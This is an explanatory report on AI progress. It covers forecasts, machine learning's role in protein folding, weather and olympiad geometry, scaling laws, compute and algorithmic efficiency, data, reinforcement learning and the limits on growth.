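AI revenue can beat forecasts for several years before it noticeably affects GDP. The three AI companies were earning $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice the forecast. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so even if every customer had been American, that revenue would have equaled only about 0.1% of GDP.

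### Where forecasts tend to run high

These cases suggest that forecasts have tended to be too low for digital tasks whose answers a program can check, and too high for work that involves the physical world, other people or a need for near-perfect reliability. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs scored attempts, which are easy to produce for a mathematics problem but hard to produce for a drive through a city. Errors also accumulate, and driving a taxi requires far greater reliability than scoring well on a benchmark. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time.

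Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a fairer test of this idea, because she chose the tasks in advance and spread them over five fields. In each field, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games and roughly on schedule in short films. In June, one of Anthropic's models finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, though no AI had yet come close to a top player at the newer and more complex *Slay the Spire 2*.

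AI did worst at planning events. Cotra found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought a 100-guest wedding was still far off because agents lack the reliability and judgement for it. This fits the pattern, but her forecast wasn't too optimistic, since she had given the wedding only a 20% chance. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

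This pattern has clear exceptions. SWE-bench Verified is digital and a program checks the answers, yet both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on it. Adversarial CIFAR-10 is also digital and easy to check, but progress on it has been among the slowest. Like driverless cars, it requires high reliability, because a picture counts only if the model withstands every attack in the test. The reliability required therefore seems to explain more of the pattern than whether the work is digital or physical.

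Revenue grew faster than forecast, even though it depends on what millions of people and companies choose to buy. Customers probably don't need a tool to be reliable if they can check its work themselves, as programmers do, so sales can rise long before AI can do a whole job alone.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of forecaster. Most of the forecasts that were too low came from contests and surveys, where people gave numbers and some were paid for accuracy. Many that were too high came from scientists and company leaders speaking in public, who had no such incentive. But a single group of forecasters questioned by AI Digest made errors in both directions. Their forecasts were too low on hacking and revenue, and too high on software repairs and public concern.

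## Whether machine learning produced most of the gains

If machine learning explains the gains, then the best system in each field that advanced should owe its lead to numbers set by training, not to rules that people wrote. This prediction would be false if a hand-written system were still the best in its field, or if a learned system did just as well after someone replaced its learned part with hand-written rules or random guesses.

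In many fields there is little point in comparing machine learning with hand-written programs, because no hand-written program could ever write a passable essay or turn a vague request into working software. Protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and olympiad mathematics are harder tests of machine learning's contribution, because each already had a strong older method.

### Protein structure

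A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. For more than 50 years, researchers tried to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier approaches. One was to simulate the physical forces involved, but this took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. The other was to use evolution. A program could copy the shape of a similar protein that a laboratory had already solved, known as a template. It could also look for positions in the chain that tend to mutate together across related species, because these are probably close to each other in the folded protein. For example, if a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one and a mutation reverses one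 charge, the protein often works better when the other reverses too. Without a good template, both approaches usually fell far short of laboratory accuracy.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses the same evolutionary clues but learns to interpret them. Its input is the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and a few templates, if any exist. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and 48 blocks of layers pass information between the two. If position A is near B and B is near C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network updates the pairs in groups of three. The last stage starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and rotates them into a shape.

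Training compares the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. DeepMind used a database of roughly 170,000 known structures, according to Freethink's *DeepMind AI cracks the code of protein structures*. DeepMind also used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the known structures.

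In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms. "In some sense the problem is solved," said John Moult, one of the contest's founders.

Other groups were using neural networks too, so that gap doesn't show how much learning contributed. Tests of AlphaFold itself are more informative. Its final step is a hand-written physics program that adjusts the atoms slightly to remove physically impossible bonds. Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate. The network also places hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a rule for scoring them.

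Human knowledge still mattered, because the geometry that researchers built into AlphaFold helped it learn from a limited number of protein structures. Earlier networks that predicted positions directly had been less accurate than hand-built methods. But the geometry only shapes how AlphaFold learns, and the trained weights make the predictions, so machine learning did produce most of the gains in protein structure prediction.

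### Weather

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate how wind, pressure, heat and moisture change over time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading model of this kind, the IFS. In 2025 it began running a machine-learning model, the AIFS, alongside it.

The AIFS predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, without having the equations of motion written into it. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

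*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the learned model's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the IFS's for most quantities. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which gives an extra half-day to a day of warning. Conventional forecasts have gained about one day of useful warning per decade, so the same improvement would ordinarily have taken roughly five to ten years.

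Learned models are especially good at predicting the paths of hurricanes. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official American ones in the 2026 season up to early September. When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, conventional models first predicted it would head towards Louisiana. Google's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

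Learned weather models have been worse at predicting a storm's strength. In 2025, ECMWF's learned model predicted strength less accurately than a forecast based on past averages. Google's model does much better and roughly matches the official forecasts.

The usual training method is one reason for this weakness. Suppose a storm's winds are equally likely to peak at 100 or 200 km/h. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 150, because that gives the lowest squared error on average, even though the winds will peak at one of the extremes. This averaging makes forecasts understate the extreme events that people most need to know about.

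Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models were still generally better for the most intense events and for record-breaking weather. The largest study of records they cite covered more than 160,000 local heat records from 2020 alone, and the physics-based model did better on them. One explanation is that a record-breaking event has no precedent in a network's training data, but the laws of physics still apply to it.

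But nearly all the evidence on records came from learned models that give a single, averaged forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible weather. Of the heat records set over land in 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

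A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9–16%, but partly by predicting too many records. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%, while WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble. For heat, the learned models' apparent weakness seems to come mainly from the type of forecast. We can't tell from one year of heat data whether the same is true of wind or rain.

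### Learned forecasts that depend on simulation

Learned models often beat the simulations, but they depend on them. The AIFS and most of its rivals train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Weather stations and satellites don't measure every part of the atmosphere, so ECMWF uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps and keeps correcting it with observations. Because of these corrections, ERA5 is closer to how the weather actually developed than the simulation alone would be, so a network trained on it can beat the simulation.

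Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes in the same way. When an upgrade to the IFS changed the soil moisture in these estimates, the AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to a false link that the network had learned. Rain makes soil wet, but the network also treated wet soil as a sign of rain. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight.

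Another IFS upgrade in 2026 made the existing AIFS less accurate, so ECMWF had to train a new version on data from the upgraded system (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*).

ECMWF is testing whether a network can forecast weather without simulated data, using an experimental model, GraphDOP, that learns only from observations. In a test on June 2022, its short-range error for temperatures near the ground was 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the IFS at the same resolution, and the two were about equal by day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the IFS was better after the first day or so, according to Boucher, Alexe and colleagues in *AI-DOP*. This suggests that simulated data is very useful but not strictly necessary. However, GraphDOP's winter forecasts were less accurate, and the published comparison covers only one summer month.

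The claim that machine learning produced most of the gains mostly holds for weather forecasting if it refers to the learned model's lead over the physics-based one. The learned model, the AIFS, and the physics-based IFS start from the same kind of estimate of today's weather, so the AIFS's advantage comes from how it turns that estimate into a forecast. But its forecasts would be much worse without decades of work on simulation.

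Combining physics-based and learned models often works better still. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a physics-based regional model gave useful forecasts of extreme rain three days ahead. When a learned global model supplied the weather at the region's edges, the forecasts were useful 8.5 days ahead. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that simple hand-written limits on the AIFS's output also substantially improved its rain forecasts. In its spring 2026 newsletter, ECMWF describes its aim as "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths".

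### Olympiad geometry

In mathematics, the claim that machine learning produced most of the gains fails one of its clearest tests, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. The system combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies hand-written geometric rules until it finds a proof or runs out of new facts.

The engine can't add anything to the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. A line from that midpoint to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two that match exactly. In AlphaGeometry, the language model suggests a point, the engine tries the proof again, and these two steps repeat.

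The language model learned to do this without any human proofs. The engine worked out the consequences of nearly a billion random diagrams, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used extra points, and the model learned from those proofs where to put the points.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 30 olympiad problems. The engine solved 14 alone, 18 when hand-written rules chose extra points to add to the diagram, and 25 when the language model chose them. This looked like good evidence that machine learning had improved the results.

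*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAGeo, a system with no neural network. Duan and colleagues made the engine about 20 times faster and first tried adding points at random. Their full system favours promising points, such as those where three or more lines meet.

| System | Source of the extra points | Solved out of 30 |
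|---|---|---|
| Original engine | None | 14 |
| Original engine | Hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 |
| Faster engine | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | New hand-written rules and random choice | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 30 |

Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25, because they found a mistake in one of its proofs. On their own set of 409 problems, most of them harder, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, with roughly the same number of attempts for each method.

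This shows that much of the apparent benefit of learning came from comparing it with weak hand-written rules, since a better engine and better rules were enough to overtake AlphaGeometry. It doesn't prove that the language model's suggestions were no better than random, because AlphaGeometry was using the slower engine and searched less widely than in the original study.

AlphaGeometry2, a learned system, had solved all 30 problems ten months before HAGeo, which solved two fewer. That margin is small, and the two systems have not been compared on the harder set. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 42 of a wider set of 50. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) explains that two of its failures were on problems that need advanced techniques missing from the engine. Its language models could suggest more points but could not add new rules to the engine.

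### From proof checkers to ordinary language

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for olympiad problems outside geometry. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learns to write proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning. Its training used 80 million mathematical statements that a program had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia. AlphaProof tried to prove them, Lean checked the results, and training made successful steps more likely. For the hardest contest problems, it also practised on variants of each problem before solving it.

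Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard working entirely in ordinary English, without a geometry engine or Lean to check its steps. So the hand-written parts that had seemed essential in 2024 were unnecessary at this level.

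The comparison between the two years isn't a controlled experiment, since the problems were different and the newer model benefited from another year of progress. But if the symbolic parts had been responsible for most of the performance in 2024, removing them should have made the results much worse.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this kind of replacement is normal in AI. His argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of it, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton then makes four historical observations, which these three fields support to different degrees.

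1. *Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into AI.* They clearly do. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the geometry engines are another.
2. *This always helps in the short term.* It did in geometry, where the first hand-written rules for extra points raised the score from 14 to 18.
3. *In the long run it stops helping, and even holds back progress.* AlphaGeometry2's missing techniques fit this well. Weather doesn't, because the physics-based models kept improving. An IFS upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest gain in its ensemble's scores for the upper atmosphere since 2011.
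4. *Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses ever more computation for search and learning.* AlphaFold and the AIFS support the part about learning, but they are weaker evidence for the part about computation. AlphaFold's main training took about a week and a half on 128 processor cores, and a learned weather forecast needs a single chip for a few minutes instead of a supercomputer. Good data and a suitable design seem to have mattered more in these two cases.

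The fourth observation also treats *search* as equal to learning. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning. So Sutton could be right about computation even in a field where machine learning did not produce the gains. The random version of Duan and colleagues' geometry system is a small example, because it succeeds by trying thousands of diagrams quickly.

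The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He connects Sutton's argument with a belief common among newcomers to AI, that giving a learning network huge computing power is better than designing a specialised structure. AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt the strong version of that belief, because its designers did both. Sutton does allow some built-in structure, and notes that modern vision networks keep a few simple assumptions about images. The disagreement is partly about how much structure is too much, which probably depends on the amount of data. A language model can learn from a large part of the internet, but AlphaFold had only about 170,000 known protein structures to learn from.

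### What the symbolic parts contribute

Gary Marcus and other critics object to giving machine learning most of the credit for the gains. They point out that leading AI systems also use search, run code, check proofs and rely on hand-built agent software, which controls what information a model receives and which tools it can use. The critics argue that these symbolic parts account for much of the systems' performance.

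Some of the gains described earlier support them. Voting, a simple hand-written rule, raised Minerva's score on MATH from about 33% to 50.3%, and GPT-4 did much better with code than without it. (The second comparison is rough, because the two versions also had different training.)

The hand-written rule made the surprise bigger, but even the 33% scored without it was far above the 12.7% that forecasters had expected.

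Credit is harder to divide when one part of a system is useless without another. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. With 300 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of finding at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, so the checker turns a very unreliable model into a reliable system. But if the model succeeded only once in a billion attempts, the same checker and number of attempts would give a chance of about 0.00003%, because the checker can only pick out correct proofs that the model has written.

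No single percentage describes machine learning's share of the gains, because the share depends on which part of a system is counted first. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems. Its engine solved 14 alone, so the language model seems to have added 11. But when Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write complete proofs without an engine, it solved none. If the count started with a language model like that, the engine would get credit for all 25.

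Checkers also help during training. AlphaProof learned from Lean's checks which steps worked, and DeepSeek's model learned from the company's reward rules which answers worked. Some of what a model has learned therefore depends on rules that people wrote, but those rules define success without explaining how to achieve it.

Better models probably explain most of the growth in AI's mathematical and programming abilities. Lean and programs for running code already existed in 2021, when models could solve very few MATH problems. These tools have improved since then, but their functions have changed little, while the models that use them have changed far more.

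Agent software is a harder case because it has improved along with the models, and many published scores measure the two together. A fair test would run old models with new software and new models with old software. If the old models caught up, the critics would be right about a large part of the recent progress.

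## How computing power, data and better methods raise capability

A hand-written program that doesn't rely on search gives the same answers on a faster computer, only sooner. MYCIN, which used 450 rules to diagnose infections in the 1970s, would diagnose no more of them on a modern chip. But developers of a learned system can use extra computing power to train a larger network on more data, and the larger network usually makes fewer mistakes. Developers of language models can predict fairly well how much the error will fall.

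### The scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

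L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

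Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Each token needs roughly two operations per weight to make the prediction, and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that held the MMLU record in 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the formula's constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974.

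If training compute increases tenfold and the increase is split equally between model size and data, each grows by √10, to 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss becomes 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493, or 1.921.

The total loss falls by only 2.7%. But no model can get below E, and the part of the loss above E falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Another tenfold rise in compute would remove about a third of what is left. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their compute to improve models steadily, and adding a fixed amount each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

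The main discovery was that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Earlier research had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind had built Gopher that way, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used about the same compute, but it did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that one rule works for large and small budgets because the scaling exponents for model size and data, α and β, are almost equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to weights at about 20.

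The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted their other two methods and the model they had built. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours off a published chart, then repeated the fit. They found that the paper had rounded its constants too much and that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20.

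*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original experiments well, but predicts a model's loss less accurately the larger that model is than the ones used to fit the formula.

Developers also have good reason to ignore the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people may prefer a smaller network trained for much longer, because it costs less to run.

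### Why a small fall in loss can matter so much

The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, so Chinchilla's was only about 1.3% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

Loss is an average over all text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right result rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. The tenfold rise in compute lowered the loss by 0.053, which is enough for about a dozen improvements of that size.

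The formula doesn't show which skills will improve, or when. A developer can forecast the next model's loss quite closely without knowing what the model will score on a mathematics exam.

### Computing power, money and chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
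| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

If a company spends 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much work per dollar, it gets 5.2 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending and a quarter from better chips.

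Since 2020 the training compute of the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold. By the formula, an increase of that size would leave about a fifth of the avoidable loss. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of new chips, partly because training runs now last longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need even more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

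### Algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. A method that needs a third as much compute has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year if model size and data stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms.

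In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence on how much better methods and data contribute. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the pre-training stage, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. With compute growing fivefold a year, better methods and data would account for about 40% of the combined growth at a threefold annual gain and about 60% at a tenfold gain.

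Ho also found the high estimates hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer one at a time with their older equivalents, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

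They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, clearly grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements showed no such pattern.

Extending these trends to the compute that leading developers used in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times:

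| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both bring far larger gains to developers with a lot of compute. At the smallest scales, the total gain is less than 100 times, even with generous allowances for untested improvements.

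The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which design new models are compared with. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Successive models of this kind seem to get 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

The exact figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million weights, and Ho objects that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The 2024 study also looked for methods whose benefit grows with scale and found the effect negligible, though it compared published models instead of running experiments.

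*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress mostly helped large models, but suggests that this may be because compute was growing. Researchers who expected ever more chips had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. They might have found different methods if the supply of chips had been fixed.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may account for the larger part of recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured the effects of data and model design separately. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results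 as much as using 12 times the compute, while the change in model design was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute.

The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

This fits the LSTM experiments. Every design Patel and Han tested was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest single change. Both studies found that later design changes gave modest gains in efficiency. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that design work mattered little. Much of it stopped very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that can't be seen in tests on small models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most.

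### How reasoning models learn

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pre-training compute grew about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and OpenAI then increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, a model it soon retired. By then companies had found another way to use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

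An invented example shows how one step of such training can teach a model to reason at length. Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 writes out its working 20% of the time and answers immediately the other 80%. In ten attempts, it writes out its working twice and is right both times, while one of its eight immediate answers is right by luck.

1. A program checks the answers and gives 1 to each of the three correct attempts and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46.
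2. DeepSeek's formula turns these rewards into +1.53 for each correct attempt and −0.65 for each wrong one.
3. The two attempts with working add up to about +3, and the eight immediate answers to about −3.
4. The program shifts the weights in proportion to these totals. With a step size of 1, averaged over the ten attempts, the probability of writing out the working rises from 20% to 25%.

Training made the model show its working more often, although nobody told it to, because answers with working were more often correct. This helps explain why the answers of DeepSeek's model grew so much longer. The lucky guess received the same reward as the careful answers, so the model learns very little from a single step and training needs a great many. Real training also uses much smaller steps and changes the probability of every token in an answer.

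Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from longer answers, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score on a school mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

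Ord also compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the non-reasoning model it probably came from. The reasoning model was somewhat better with answers of the same length, but most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times longer. So reinforcement learning seems to have helped largely by teaching models to use more time.

### Whether progress sped up

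In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which means constant progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The rest included a line with a bend at whatever date fitted best, several curves that steepen gradually, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

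A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, moved the date forward and repeated the process.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The leading score on the Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and by 14 points a year afterwards.

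The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit the results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the lack of acceleration on WeirdML supports the view that this training caused the acceleration on other benchmarks. The evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

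The test can't separate the possible causes, because more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for each answer all arrived within a few months of one another. Several of the steepening curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so these results don't show whether progress moved to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. The Capabilities Index so far supports a steady rate, because seven months later Epoch AI still described the index's growth since September 2024 as a straight line.

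### Whether money and chips are the real cause

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that scale is the main reason the best models outperform others. This partly supports the view that companies bought their progress and that machine learning deserves little of the credit. But shared advances and companies' private methods matter more for smaller models, which can now do what only far larger ones could do before.

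Compute alone does not determine how well a model performs. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute but performed differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, but Ho notes that it does substantially better on MMLU. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

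If companies had bought the same chips but kept using the LSTM, they would have needed about 350 times as much compute to match an early transformer at 2023 scale, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would have delayed them by more than three and a half years. More compute would still have improved the LSTM because it is a learned system, but would not have improved a set of hand-written rules like MYCIN's.

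The spending is also partly a result of the progress. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and growth like this pays for more chips. Spending explains much of the pace of progress, but it raised capability through machine learning, by paying for chips to train and run neural networks.

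### How long the growth can last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for this total. The paper also estimated that developers would be training on all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

The scaling law gives a rough check on those dates. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion weights and need 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it would reach 2.7 × 10^28 operations in about two and a half years, so the text would run out around the start of 2028. Developers who train small models on more text than the scaling law recommends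 would run out sooner.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of good web text has already begun. The shortage made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

Data quality may be a harder limit. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work for AI to learn from. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have nobody to copy. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. It argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so training can still reward work better than any human example. This argument is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

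NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 already faces delays or cancellation. The wait for electrical transformers, which change voltage on the grid, has grown from about two years to four or five.

Others think electricity has not been the main constraint so far. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a calculation by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov. With 2024 infrastructure, American AI systems produced about 125 tokens per person per day, while the electricity supply could have supported about 44,500. The shortage was therefore in installed chips. But power becomes the limit by 2028 in the same calculation, so the two sides disagree mostly about timing.

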